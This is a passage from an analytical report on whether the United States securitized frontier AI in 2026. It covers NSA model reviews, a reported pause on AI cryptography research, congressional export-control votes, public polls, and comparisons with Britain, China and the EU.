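The section ends by stating that nothing in it authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. This is evidence against securitization, because a government that wanted control over releases would have had little reason to disclaim the most obvious way of getting it. But the clause limits only what officials can do under that section, and the order elsewhere preserves agencies' existing legal powers. The Commerce Department could therefore require a licence for two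 of Anthropic's models under export law ten days later without contradicting the order. Developers also cannot sue to enforce the clause, because the order creates no legal rights against the government.

Keeping the benchmark secret has an ordinary justification, since a developer that knew the test questions could train a model to do badly on them, and detailed tests of hacking ability might help attackers. But the secret benchmark also affects how officials treat commercial products. The law firm Ropes & Gray points out that developers may not know in advance whether a model will meet the threshold, and that the criteria do not go through the public comment that usually accompanies federal standards. It also warns that voluntary schemes tend to become expected practice once most companies join, which would put pressure on any developer that stayed out.

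Trump had nearly signed a stronger version on 21 May. The White House had already invited leading AI executives to the signing, according to Lennett's *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (2026). Trump rejected the draft hours beforehand, reportedly after his former AI adviser David Sacks raised concerns. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a lobbying firm, reports that the draft gave the government up to 90 days with a covered model, while some in the industry wanted 14 days. The other notable change added the commerce secretary to the officials whom the agencies had to consult.

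The rest of the order changed little, and *White House Releases Executive Order on AI* (Pompilio, 2026) called it nearly identical to a draft that Politico had published. The industry won a shorter window, but the NSA's director kept the final say over the threshold, and the criteria stayed secret.

### How the review has worked in practice

The 60 days ended on 1 August. The benchmark is secret, so outsiders cannot tell where the NSA's director set the threshold or which models have crossed it. OpenAI's limited release of GPT-5.6 in late June resembled the order's scheme, because the company had shared its partners' names with officials, but it came before the scheme was due. By August a senior NSA official was saying the agency wanted access to "all" models, which would make the threshold matter much less.

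The main public account of the reviews is still *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026), the Axios article of 6 December about rejected models. VandeHei also writes that the NSA "occasionally slows" unreleased models. He names no sources for either claim and says only that he had spent the week in Washington and San Francisco. He finds it unclear why officials keep the reviews quiet.

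The article does not make clear which rejected models VandeHei meant. He may have been thinking partly of cases that were already public, such as Fable 5, Mythos 5 and the limited release of GPT-5.6. In that case the article adds little, and an observer who scored it as new evidence would be counting the same episodes twice. If he meant models that the public has never heard of, the government has been exercising something close to a veto, despite the clause that disclaims one.

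A hidden veto would also have to be fairly narrow, because developers have kept releasing more capable models since June. The government might still have delayed some of them or asked for changes before release. That would fit the word "slows", but it would give the NSA less power than a licensing office has.

### The pause on cryptography research

There is better evidence that the NSA intervened in cryptography research. Several news organisations reported a pause, and the companies have confirmed part of the background.

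In July 2026 Anthropic was still publishing cryptography research. OECD's *Anthropic's Claude AI Uncovers Cryptographic Vulnerabilities, Raising Security Concerns* (2026) records that Claude had found weaknesses in some cryptographic methods, though none that compromised a system in use. According to VandeHei, the administration and the leading developers began private talks that summer. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google reported much faster progress than expected on the mathematics behind encryption. They had not broken encryption, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power.

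The NSA then asked them to stop, according to two unnamed sources in a Reuters story published by Geo News, *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026). One source said that Anthropic's work had been on hold since October. Google's had nearly stopped in November. The Information reported on 30 November that OpenAI had recently paused its work.

On 3 December *The New York Times*, also relying on unnamed people, attributed the pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic to the NSA. *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026) summarises the newspaper's account, in which the agency asked the companies to confine any further research to a small team that would coordinate closely with it. VandeHei, however, was unsure whether every company had complied.

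By then the NSA, CISA and the White House cyber office had warned publicly, in a joint statement on 2 December, that American AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptography currently in use". The three offices saw no "immediate and widespread threat". The NSA gave a stronger warning in a separate advisory the same day, quoted by Tsai (2026) in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*. The agency called the discoveries and quantum computing together a "significant threat" and told operators of the government's most sensitive networks to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to resist quantum computers.

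Paoletto notes in *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* that the agency did not identify the affected systems, and quotes a cryptographer who called such a warning "quite rare". The advisory is still weak evidence of securitization, because protecting classified networks is the NSA's ordinary job and Trump had already ordered a faster move to post-quantum cryptography in June.

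Anthropic and OpenAI gave their own account in a joint statement on 5 December (Anthropic, 2026). They said their researchers had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models, and that they had promptly told the government. They had since restricted access to the findings and had been in "close consultation on what to disclose and when". They would not publish their methods or exactly when they found the weaknesses, and they were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone attack widely used encryption. Reviery's *What OpenAI and Anthropic’s cryptography statement says, and doesn’t* (2026) separates the claims readers can check from those they must take on trust, and criticizes the companies for explaining who found the weaknesses but saying almost nothing about what they were.

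The companies did not mention a pause in their statement. They argued that slowing legitimate research would not keep adversaries from making similar discoveries, which suggests they disagreed with at least part of what the NSA wanted. The next day Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, sounded more accepting of the government's role. He told a podcast that who sees such work, and when, was a decision "the government correctly has decided they get to make". He did not confirm the pause either, but his remark is the clearest statement from a named insider that the government had claimed authority over the research.

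On 7 December Reuters reported that the NSA was considering further restrictions and had shared its proposals with the companies. The proposals included security clearances for people in the AI industry who do sensitive cryptography work, and a requirement to give the NSA a first look at any significant finding. The agency also wanted to limit how commercial users could use AI to find weaknesses in encryption. Reuters could not establish whether the rules would be binding or which agency would enforce them.

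The clearance proposal would be a particularly large change, because governments have rarely required clearances for theoretical science. AI companies employ many foreign experts, who would need exemptions or have to leave the work to Americans. One of the Reuters sources said some foreign cryptographers might lose the right to read their own discoveries if those were classified. That would be closer to the controls on nuclear information than to anything the NSA obtained in its disputes with cryptographers in the 1970s.

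It is unclear which law would allow any of this. According to Democracy Now!'s *NSA Push to Nationalize AI Encryption Research Is Dangerous Threat to Speech* (2026), the NSA directed the companies to limit their work, and academics would lose access to AI tools for encryption research. If the NSA only made a request, it needed no special legal power, and the companies had no order to challenge in court. They still had good reason to comply, because they had seen the government cut off Anthropic's contracts and models earlier in the year.

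On 8 December the NSA publicly disputed the accounts of a pause (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*). The agency could truthfully say that it is not slowing AI even if it had asked for a halt to one narrow kind of research. It also has an obvious interest in the matter, and in 1979 its director made a false denial about an encryption standard. The unnamed sources may have interests too, since Reuters reports that researchers are frustrated by the pause, and publicity could help to end it.

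| Measure | Named threat | Reach beyond defence use | Procedure bypassed | Lasts or spreads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order of 2 June | Models with advanced cyber capabilities | Commercial models whose developers take part | Public comment on the criteria | In force since June |
| Rejection of models, as Axios reports it | Not stated | Unreleased commercial models | Published criteria, reasons and appeal | Unknown |
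| Pause on cryptography research | AI that could break encryption, and theft of the work | Civilian researchers at three companies | Any formal order that a court could review | At Anthropic since October; then at other companies |
| Proposed cryptography rules | The same | Researchers and commercial users | Unknown | Not adopted by early December |

Leverage is a poor explanation for the pause, because the NSA approached three competitors and only Anthropic had a serious dispute with the government. The request covered a capability regardless of who had developed it, as one would expect if the government feared the technology. If the reports are accurate, the request also gave a security agency influence over civilian research for weeks or months.

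However, the NSA may have feared code-breaking more than frontier AI. It worried about civilian cryptographers long before language models existed, and Altman himself called encryption a special case. On this view, the agency would have been just as alarmed if university mathematicians had made the discoveries, and the pause extends an old security policy to a new tool. Similar requests in other fields, such as biology or ordinary software security, would suggest a concern with frontier AI itself. The rejected models might be an example, but VandeHei does not explain why the government objected to them.

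### Arguments for and against restricting the research

Supporters of a restriction worry most about theft. According to VandeHei, some intelligence officials fear that China could steal the companies' work and use it to break encryption. A description of a mathematical attack may be much smaller than a model's weights and easier to steal, and nobody can recall it once it leaks. Unlike better laboratory security, stopping the research also removes what spies would steal.

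The other main argument is that every month before an attack becomes available gives defenders more time. An attacker can use a new method as soon as it works, while banks, hospitals and governments may need years to replace the encryption in their systems. Anthropic and OpenAI, which have more expertise than most organisations, expect to finish replacing theirs in the first half of 2027. The NSA adds that adversaries are already collecting encrypted messages to read later. Delay makes some of those messages less valuable.

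Opponents reply that others will find the same mathematics. Christopher Soghoian, a cybersecurity researcher, told Reuters that foreign companies would do the work Americans could not, and said, "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math." One of the Reuters sources said some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones. If that gap also applied to code-breaking, a Chinese developer could by about January reach the point where Anthropic stopped in October, months before even Anthropic and OpenAI had replaced their encryption. But the estimate is a poor guide to this skill because the discoveries came from unreleased models, which may be further ahead. A pause would also delay rivals for longer if they depended on stealing American work.

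Defenders also need the research. Castro (2026), in *The Government Should Not Restrict AI Encryption Research*, argues that having fewer researchers looking for weaknesses would leave consumers, companies and the government more exposed. Cryptographers trust a system only after many people have tried and failed to break it, so a general halt could also leave the world moving quickly to replacement methods that researchers had stopped testing with the best available tools. Geller (2026), in *AI encryption research spurs government-industry clash over potential restrictions*, reports that large companies and independent experts agree that controls would harm national security.

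The proposal for a first look raises a conflict of interest, because the NSA breaks other countries' codes as well as protecting American ones. It could use an early report to warn the public or to exploit the weakness first. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, argues that the government's process for deciding whether to disclose security flaws favours secrecy and probably does not cover attacks on the mathematics of encryption. In this case the government warned the public within months, earlier than the companies expected, according to VandeHei. This is to the agency's credit, although it may have had little choice once three companies and their staff knew.

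Separating publication from research resolves some of the disagreement. Companies can keep an attack confidential while a trusted group continues to study it, much as the NSA reportedly proposed with its small team. The remaining dispute is over who belongs to the group and who decides when it may publish. The risk of theft is a reason to keep the group small and secure, but not a reason to let an intelligence agency choose its members.

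### Reasoning from secret evidence

Most of the evidence for a pause comes from anonymous sources. An observer can still use it in the test if they estimate how likely the reports, rather than the pause itself, would be under each explanation, allowing for the chance that the reports are wrong.

Suppose a measure like the pause has a probability of 0.30 if the government has securitized frontier AI and 0.03 if it is doing ordinary defence work. If officials published the measure, the likelihood ratio would be 10. The table shows how the ratio falls when the observer has only news reports. All the numbers are illustrative.

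| Evidence | Chance of the reports if the measure exists | Chance of the reports if it does not | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published order | Not needed | Not needed | 10 |
| Several outlets citing unnamed people | 0.5 | 0.01 | About 6 |
| One article that identifies no source | 0.5 | 0.05 | About 3 |

The chance of reports from several outlets is 0.30 × 0.5 + 0.70 × 0.01 = 0.157 under securitization and 0.03 × 0.5 + 0.97 × 0.01 = 0.0247 under ordinary engagement, so the ratio is about 6. The pause belongs in the row for several outlets, and the rejected models belong in the last row. The ratio of 6 may be too high, because journalists at different outlets could have spoken to the same few people.

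Official silence supports neither side, because an agency would say nothing whether or not it was secretly reviewing models. Denials are only slightly more useful. In 2014 Bloomberg cited two anonymous sources who said the NSA had known about Heartbleed, a serious flaw in popular encryption software, for at least two years and had exploited it. The NSA denied this, as it probably would have done even if the story were true.

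Changes in behaviour are better evidence, because even a secret rule has to change what people do. Competitors may drop the same line of research within weeks, or a laboratory may stop publishing in a field. Officials may urge an expensive precaution without giving the full reason. Experts may admit to knowing something they cannot discuss, as the chief executive of Cloudflare, an internet company, did when he wrote that it had been briefed. As Soghoian understands it, those who know the details are sworn to secrecy, and anyone who spoke out would risk losing access to further information. If so, the government may be able to keep experts quiet without a legal penalty.

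Each of these signs also has an innocent explanation. Companies might stop publishing because they had independently decided that it was dangerous, and a briefing before a public warning is normal practice. But on 30 November, while its cryptography work was supposedly on hold, Anthropic published research on lattices, the mathematics behind the new post-quantum standards. Outside cryptographers found it interesting but no threat to encryption in use. Perhaps Anthropic had finished the papers before the pause, or the NSA had no objection to harmless results. Either way, the publication would be hard to reconcile with a ban on all cryptography research.

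In early December, experts tried to identify the hidden discoveries from the methods that the NSA flagged for removal in its guidance. Rob Joyce, a former NSA official, warned that people were reading too much into the government's advice. Specialists who have already decided what to look for can find a pattern in almost any technical document. Observers can reduce this risk by first asking what the guidance would have looked like without a secret discovery. Much of it might have been the same, since the government had for years wanted organisations to replace their encryption because of quantum computers.

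A better check will be possible after mid-2027, by which time Anthropic and OpenAI plan to have replaced their encryption. Secrecy will then do less to protect them, though slower organisations will still be exposed. If the companies later publish their findings on a date they choose, the episode will look more like a long version of normal security practice. If they still need the NSA's agreement, or if only cleared staff may continue the work, the agency will have kept its authority after the original emergency eased.

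## Whether Congress, companies and the public accept the claim

Anthropic and OpenAI reportedly paused cryptography research at the NSA's request, but argued in public against slowing such work. They may have complied without agreeing, and in securitization theory a securitizing move succeeds only if its audience accepts the claim. Compliance is easier to see than acceptance, so an observer has to look at what each audience does when it has a real choice.

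Legislators show that they accept the claim when they vote for a new government power, especially over the objections of a president or a powerful industry. Their silence while the executive acts is much weaker evidence. A company shows acceptance by asking for a control that would restrict itself, or by keeping to one after the pressure has gone. Members of the public show it by supporting a particular measure when they know its drawbacks, which is stronger evidence than agreeing that AI is dangerous. Court rulings are a poorer guide because a judge can uphold a measure without sharing the fear behind it.

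### What Congress has voted for

The Remote Access Security Act would let the Commerce Department control foreigners' use of American technology over a network. The department could then require a licence when, for example, a Chinese company rents advanced chips in a data centre abroad. Representative Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced the bill in April 2025 with three other Republicans and two Democrats (U.S. Congress, *Remote Access Security Act*, 2025). The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 51–0. On 12 January 2026 the House passed it 369–22 after about 14 minutes of debate, with all the no votes coming from Republicans (Chemical Facility Security News, *HR 2683 Passes in House*, 2026). Senator Dave McCormick, a Pennsylvania Republican, had introduced a companion bill in December 2025. wtfvote.us' *Remote Access Security Act* lists referral to the Senate Banking Committee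 as the latest step.

In the House debate, printed in the Congressional Record's *Remote Access Security Act* (2026), members of both parties described China's use of American chips as a danger to national security and said that the Commerce Department lacked the power to deal with it. Lawler told the House that "physical export controls do not apply to remote access of items". Five months later the department treated remote use of two Anthropic models as an export anyway. The vote therefore supports the government's claim about the danger but weakens its claim that it had legal authority in June.

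The second inference is weaker than the first. Gabe Amo, the Democrat who managed the debate for his party, said only that the law did not "explicitly" cover remote access, and legislators sometimes pass a bill to remove doubt about a power an agency may already have. But the belief in a gap was widespread. On 25 June, while the restriction on Fable 5 was in force, *H.R. 2683 / S. 3519, Remote Access Security Act* (2026), an endorsement by the advocacy group FDD Action, still urged Congress to close the "loophole".

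The bill's text is also broader than the debate suggested. Michael Baumgartner, a Republican co-sponsor, said that it concerned people from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, but its definition covers any "foreign person" if the commerce secretary determines that the use could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. The secretary would have to keep two committees informed about planned rules but would not need their approval. The bill would settle whether the commerce department can control use over a network, but not whether export law covers commercial AI models.

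The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) reports that three bills on chips and chipmaking equipment were in the House's final version of the annual defence bill by 9 December, and that Congress was on track to pass it within days. The three are the AI Overwatch Act, the Chip Security Act and the Match Act. The AI Overwatch Act would block sales to China of chips as powerful as Nvidia's Blackwell line for at least 18 months. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) explains that the act would not block sales of the older H200, which the government allows into China case by case.

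A year earlier, Nvidia had led a successful effort, with White House backing, to strip a similar measure from the defence bill. A scandal over chips diverted to China partly explains the change. Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, first signalled his support on 3 December, the day his committee questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, about the diversion, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). But the measure already had support from both parties, so the hearing better explains the speed of the final agreement than the support for it. Senator Jim Banks, a Republican, had introduced the AI Overwatch Act in April with three Democrats and two Republicans, and his office said in July that it was in the Senate's version of the defence bill (Prokerala's *Republican Senator says US must pass chip export-control law now*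 (2026)).

The AI Overwatch Act would largely put the administration's existing ban into statute, but the president could no longer lift the ban as part of a trade deal. Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026) describes Senate Democrats pressing Trump on the subject in September, when he met China's leader. Officials cannot use a control as leverage if they cannot trade it away, so Congress's support for such a control is good evidence that it accepts the claim about a rival's AI.

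Congress has not accepted the claim about AI itself to the same degree. None of these four bills would make an American developer seek approval before releasing a model at home. They also limit the executive mainly by stopping it from relaxing controls. Some members have worried instead that the executive uses security powers too freely, but the four who questioned the June directive did so in a non-binding letter.

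### The White House Accord

Six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Trump on 29 September 2026: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI. Microsoft and Amazon are not among them. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. It had no timetable until 3 December, when the companies agreed these dates with Trump's Super Intelligence Force, as listed by Stan:

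| Deadline | What each company will do |
|---|---|
| End of December 2026 | Set up its own safety-monitoring team, appoint an outside auditor, and publish a plan and schedule for technical controls |
| End of January 2027 | Adopt minimum standards for those controls, and try to convene a committee of independent directors to check compliance |

The accord is close to ordinary self-regulation. Each company hires its own auditor and writes its own minimum standards. The accord sets no deadline for the auditors to finish, and the board meeting is only an aim. It doesn't bypass any procedure or give any security agency a say over a release. Unusually, an intelligence chief led the government's side.

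We can infer little about what a company believes from its decision to sign. A developer would sign if it feared its own models, feared regulation or wanted good publicity. Nvidia signed although Huang had called the risks overblown. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, stressed the need for public confidence that the technology works as intended. It also reports that the White House was considering whether to make the accord binding. A company might therefore sign a mild agreement to avoid a stricter one.

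Even a binding version of the accord could be ordinary regulation if a civilian agency enforced it and companies could appeal. Who reads the auditors' reports matters more than whether the accord is binding. If the reports go to a company's board, the accord resembles financial auditing. It would be much closer to the licensing system that Trump's June order disclaimed if an intelligence agency had to see them before a model's release.

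### What the companies have asked for

A company's requests to the government are better evidence of whether it accepts the claim than what it signs, because the company chooses what to request. Leading developers have asked the government to act on the danger of AI itself, for example when they called for more oversight in September. Sam Altman of OpenAI had already published a detailed framework for regulation after the June order, according to puresource-news, a website that reposts news stories.

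On the whole, the developers accept that AI is dangerous but resist putting a security agency in charge, the step that would make AI a security matter. OpenAI argued that a civilian body should evaluate models, and complained that the government's reviews were not sustainable. The main exception is Altman's acceptance of government control over who sees discoveries in cryptography, which he treated as a special case. The developers may prefer a civilian regulator for commercial as well as principled reasons, since it usually publishes its rules and companies can sue it.

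Nvidia's position is less clear. It lobbied against chip controls in 2025, but Huang's prepared testimony on 3 December included the sentence "America's national security comes first." He also said that until recently he had not clearly seen Nvidia's place in geopolitics. Banks replied that this contradicted everything Huang had told senators in private. A chief executive whom senators are questioning about smuggled chips has a strong reason to sound loyal, whatever he thinks of the controls. Nvidia's lobbying after the scandal fades will be better evidence of its position than the testimony.

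### What the polls asked

Most polls on AI measure whether people are worried, not whether they want security agencies to take charge. Gallup worked with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank, on two sets of findings from 2025. Vigers and Lall's *American Views on AI, National Security in 5 Charts* covers foreign attacks, and their *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* covers the choice between rules and speed.

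Three polls followed in September 2026, soon after Amodei's essay and Trump's "hoax" posts, so they may have caught a temporary peak in concern. They are YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), and an AP-NORC survey summarised in Labow's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026). The latest is the Reagan Institute's *2026 Reagan National Defense Survey* (2026), conducted in the days after the November elections. Its advisory board includes the head of the aerospace industry's trade association and an adviser at Palantir.

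The table paraphrases the questions and gives results for American adults.

| Subject | Question | Result | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| National security | How likely are AI attacks by foreign governments? | 87% at least somewhat likely | Vigers and Lall |
| National security | Should chip trade policy put preventing a Chinese military advantage in AI first, or let American firms sell abroad? | 64% prevent, 24% sell | Prokerala |
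| National security | Should the government strictly limit sales of the most advanced AI chips to China? | 57% support, 36% oppose | Prokerala |
| Safety | Should the government keep rules for AI safety and data security even if development slows, or go as fast as possible with fewer rules? | 80% rules, 9% speed | Vigers and Lall |
| Safety | Are you concerned that AI could threaten human survival? | 73% concerned | Quinnipiac University Poll |
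| Safety | Should AI companies have to meet independent safety standards? | 86% support | Quinnipiac University Poll |
| Safety and jobs | Should the government prioritise keeping AI under human control, and protecting workers? | About 80% for each | Labow |

Large majorities accept that AI could be dangerous, both in a rival's hands and in itself. None of these questions is about whether a security agency should be able to stop a release, choose a model's customers or classify private research. A civilian regulator could set both an independent safety standard and a rule that keeps AI under human control. The results are therefore evidence that the public accepts that there is a threat, but they don't show whether it would accept extraordinary measures.

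Americans' priorities suggest that they do not see AI purely as a security issue. Wæver held that a security threat is presented as coming before all other business. In the survey, Americans wanted the government to protect workers about as much as they wanted it to keep AI under control, although they did not have to choose between the two.

Question wording affects these numbers a good deal. The two chip questions came from the same survey, but support was seven points higher when the question mentioned a Chinese military advantage. Banks told a defence conference that "over 60 per cent" of Americans thought the country should not send its best chips to China, but the question about selling those chips got 57%. His figure fits the other question, which was about the general aim of trade policy.

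The 80% who preferred rules over speed were answering a question that combined AI safety with data security, so a person worried only about identity theft would probably have chosen the same answer as one worried about extinction. Respondents were also told that keeping the rules would mean slower development. Support might have been lower if they had been told it would mean China leading in AI. The right comparison would be to ask two groups about the same measure, naming a civilian regulator to one group and the NSA to the other.

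*No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compares five surveys about AI and finds that negative answers outnumbered positive ones in all five. When Pew offered a middle answer, 37% of people chose it, while 52% were more concerned than excited and 9% were more excited than concerned. Question wording, including whether there is a middle option, therefore changes the size of the majority more than its direction.

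Opinion also differs by party. In the YouGov poll, 53% of Democrats called the risks of AI very serious, compared with 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans. The lower concern among Republicans gives Trump little electoral reason to treat AI itself as an emergency. The public also would not readily defer to either party, since Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reports little confidence in either one's ability to manage the technology.

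### Whether the executive needs acceptance

A sceptic could say that acceptance doesn't matter. The commerce secretary restricted Fable 5 with a letter, and the NSA reportedly halted research with a request, both without first consulting Congress or the public. If the executive can act alone, a researcher who waits for signs of acceptance will miss securitization while it is happening.

The executive branch has acted largely, but not entirely, without Congress. The June directive and the Pentagon designation that remains in force each rest on a law that Congress passed in 2018. Congress consented in advance, with other threats in mind, and officials then applied the powers to a new threat. Floyd describes this as one form of exception.

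A common argument is that security measures tend not to last unless others accept the claim behind them. The Commerce Department withdrew its restriction after 18 days, and a court blocked Hegseth's ban on contractors' dealings with Anthropic. In the 1970s the NSA failed to gain control of cryptography research after Congress and the White House declined to support it. By contrast, the Atomic Energy Act, which Congress passed in 1946, has controlled nuclear information ever since.

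Other cases don't fit the reply well. Export limits on encryption lasted for decades despite the industry's objections. Anthropic's designation has been in place since March, though the company opposes it. Chip controls on China have had more support in Congress than any other measure, yet two administrations kept changing them, and the Trump administration loosened them in exchange for a share of the revenue. The withdrawal in June is also ambiguous. Anthropic made concessions first, so officials may have stopped because they had got what they wanted.

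Acceptance seems to matter most when it becomes law, because a statute can outlast both the officials who backed it and the fear that prompted it. A measure that rests on officials' discretion lasts only as long as they want it and the courts allow it. Eventual reversal is less of a safeguard for frontier AI than it was for encryption, however, because models are sold for such a short time that an unpopular measure may have most of its effect before it is reversed.

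## The same test in Britain, China and the European Union

Other governments face the same frontier models as the United States. If the models' capabilities alone were enough to make a government set aside its normal rules, we would expect similar measures elsewhere. If the United States were the only one to do so, the cause would more likely be American politics, or the fact that most of the leading developers are American. Britain, China and the European Union all use the language of security about AI, but they give power over it to very different bodies.

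### Similar words, different institutions

In *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, Guo and Zhang (2026) compared official American, EU and Chinese texts on AI from 2023 to 2025 to find out why governments that all talk about safety and risk regulate AI so differently. Their sources include the EU's AI Act, President Biden's executive order and China's Global AI Governance Initiative, but they do not give the total number of documents.

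They used semantic network analysis, which maps the words that occur near one another. Software moved a window 15 terms wide through each set of texts and recorded which terms appeared in it together. Common words often meet by chance, so the researchers scored each pair by its normalised pointwise mutual information (NPMI):

NPMI(x, y) = log₂[P(x, y) ÷ (P(x) × P(y))] ÷ −log₂P(x, y)

P(x) is the share of windows that contain the word x, and P(x, y) is the share that contain both x and y. The score is 0 if the two words appear together as often as expected by chance, and 1 if neither appears without the other.

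The researchers then looked for the most important terms in each network, using two measures. Degree centrality is the share of the other terms that a term is linked to, and they read a high score as a sign of what the government regards as the problem. Eigenvector centrality is higher for terms linked to well-connected terms, and they read a high score as a sign of how the government acts on the problem.

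| Measure | EU | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest degree centrality | "high risk" (0.367) | "risk" (0.388) | *anquan*, "safety" or "security" (0.286) |
| Highest eigenvector centrality | "conformity assessment" (0.455) | "education" (0.437) | "generative synthesis" (0.484) |
| Closest neighbour of "safety" (NPMI) | "health" (0.517) | "robustness" (0.383) | "stability" (0.242) |

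Guo and Zhang conclude that similar language has led to different institutions. The EU treats AI as a product that needs certification before sale. The United States treats it as a system whose reliability can be improved, and leaves the details to each sector. China treats it as infrastructure that must not disturb social order.

The European result has the best support, since "health" and "safety" appeared together in 715 windows. The support for the American result is much weaker. "Robustness" and "reliability", the two closest neighbours of "safety", each appeared in exactly 15 windows. A word that occurs once falls within 15 successive windows, so each of these words seems to occur only once in the American texts. President Trump also revoked Biden's order in January 2025, and the study ends before the American measures of 2026.

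The study assumes that all three governments have securitized AI and examines what they did next. The central terms in the European and American networks refer to certificates, schools and workplaces, and none refers to a security body. This is weak evidence against securitization in those years, because texts about regulation would naturally focus on regulators.

### What changed at Britain's AI institute

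On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, told the Munich Security Conference that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. The institute tests advanced models and studies how to make them safer. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* announced a new criminal misuse team that would work with the Home Office on problems such as fraud and AI-generated images of child sexual abuse. The institute would no longer focus on bias or freedom of speech.

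The rest of the remit changed less than the name suggests. Despite its headline, *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic* (Meyer, 2025) notes that the original institute already studied whether AI could help people make chemical or biological weapons, and whether humanity might lose control of it. Kyle (2025) told the chair of the House of Commons science committee that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people who misuse them, and that Britain must not ignore this possibility. He added that other government programmes were dealing with bias. At the launch he had said that the institute's work "won't change".

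The partnerships drew more criticism. The institute was to work with the Ministry of Defence's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory and with the National Cyber Security Centre. The AI Now Institute's *Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition* took the partnership with the laboratory as a sign that the government was turning to military uses of frontier AI. Kyle's letter describes a narrower role, in which defence scientists help assess what models can do in fields with both civilian and military uses. Neither partner gained the power to stop a model's release, so this is ordinary defence engagement. The security framing was not entirely new in 2025. PRIO, a peace research institute in Oslo, dates the merging of AI and cybersecurity in British policy to the launch of ChatGPT in late 2022.

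In July 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham's government made a bigger organisational change by moving responsibility for the institute to a new office that serves the prime minister and the Cabinet. The office also houses an AI taskforce whose main job is to promote growth and improve public services, according to the Cabinet Office's *AI to power change at the heart of government* (2026). Patrick Vallance, a former chief scientific adviser, chairs it. The move brought the institute closer to political leaders, much as staff at its American counterpart came to report to the White House, but it did not put an intelligence official in charge.

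The institute's staff also remained largely technical. It had more than a hundred technical experts by October, according to the AI minister's speech *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (Narayan, 2026). Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, stepped back from full-time work in September for personal reasons and became vice-chair of the institute and security adviser to the taskforce (Cabinet Office, *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute*, 2026). She had helped to set up the institute and did not come from an intelligence agency.

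The AI Security Institute has kept publishing research, whereas the American centre had stopped by November 2026. Its continued publication is better evidence about the institute than its name. The institute features a study in *Science* of how chatbots persuade people, a subject well outside traditional defence work. It also reports that two open-weight Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. An intelligence agency might well have kept that comparison secret.

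### A request from Washington and a warning from London

The British institute cannot compel a company to let it test a model. Its access proved fragile in September 2026, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*. They cite a Politico report that the White House had asked leading developers to withhold new models from the institute until American agencies had finished their own reviews. The institute regained access after 17 days.

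This episode is better evidence about the United States than about Britain. If the report is accurate, the American government used a request to control which allied government could examine a commercial product, and when. That goes beyond testing models for its own use. But the delay was short, and the government might have wanted the first look for prestige or bargaining as well as security.

Burnham sounded more alarmed that autumn. On 30 November he told a parliamentary committee that AI was advancing towards systems that could build themselves without human control, which he called "a dangerous tipping point" (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports that the AI Security Institute had found "significant limitations" in current safety methods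 and no reliable proof that they would work on more powerful systems.

In securitization theory, this comes close to a securitizing move with humanity as the referent object. But Burnham's measures were mostly ordinary. He created a Cabinet committee, promised to seek an international agreement during Britain's G20 presidency in 2027, and asked companies to be open about risks and accept independent evaluation. A cybersecurity bill, which Parliament would have to pass in the normal way, would require essential services and data centres to report serious attacks within 24 hours.

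Narayan had taken a similar position in October. He compared the government's task to that of the factory inspectorate of 1833, a civilian regulator that began with four inspectors. He told developers that they should "not release the system" if they could not adequately control the risks, according to the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026). That leaves the decision to developers, but he promised to legislate where necessary, so the government may yet take a stronger role.

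### A sovereign model with defence firms

In June 2026 a group of large companies backed a plan for a British frontier model called Lumen Sovereign. Its developer is Cosine, a London company founded in 2023 that builds AI for defence, national security and regulated industries, according to Tech.eu's *Cosine secures industry backing for Britain's first sovereign frontier model* (2026). "Sovereign" here means British organisations can develop and run the model without depending on foreign suppliers.

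IT Brief UK's *Cosine assembles UK coalition for sovereign AI model* (2026) lists 11 companies that signed memoranda of understanding for the model's design phase. Four are defence suppliers: BAE Systems, Babcock, Thales UK and Leonardo UK. The other seven include banks, telecoms companies and the London Stock Exchange's parent. Cosine plans to train the model on Isambard-AI, a British supercomputer, with computing time from a £500 million government programme (City AM's *Britain's first sovereign AI model secures blue-chip backing*).

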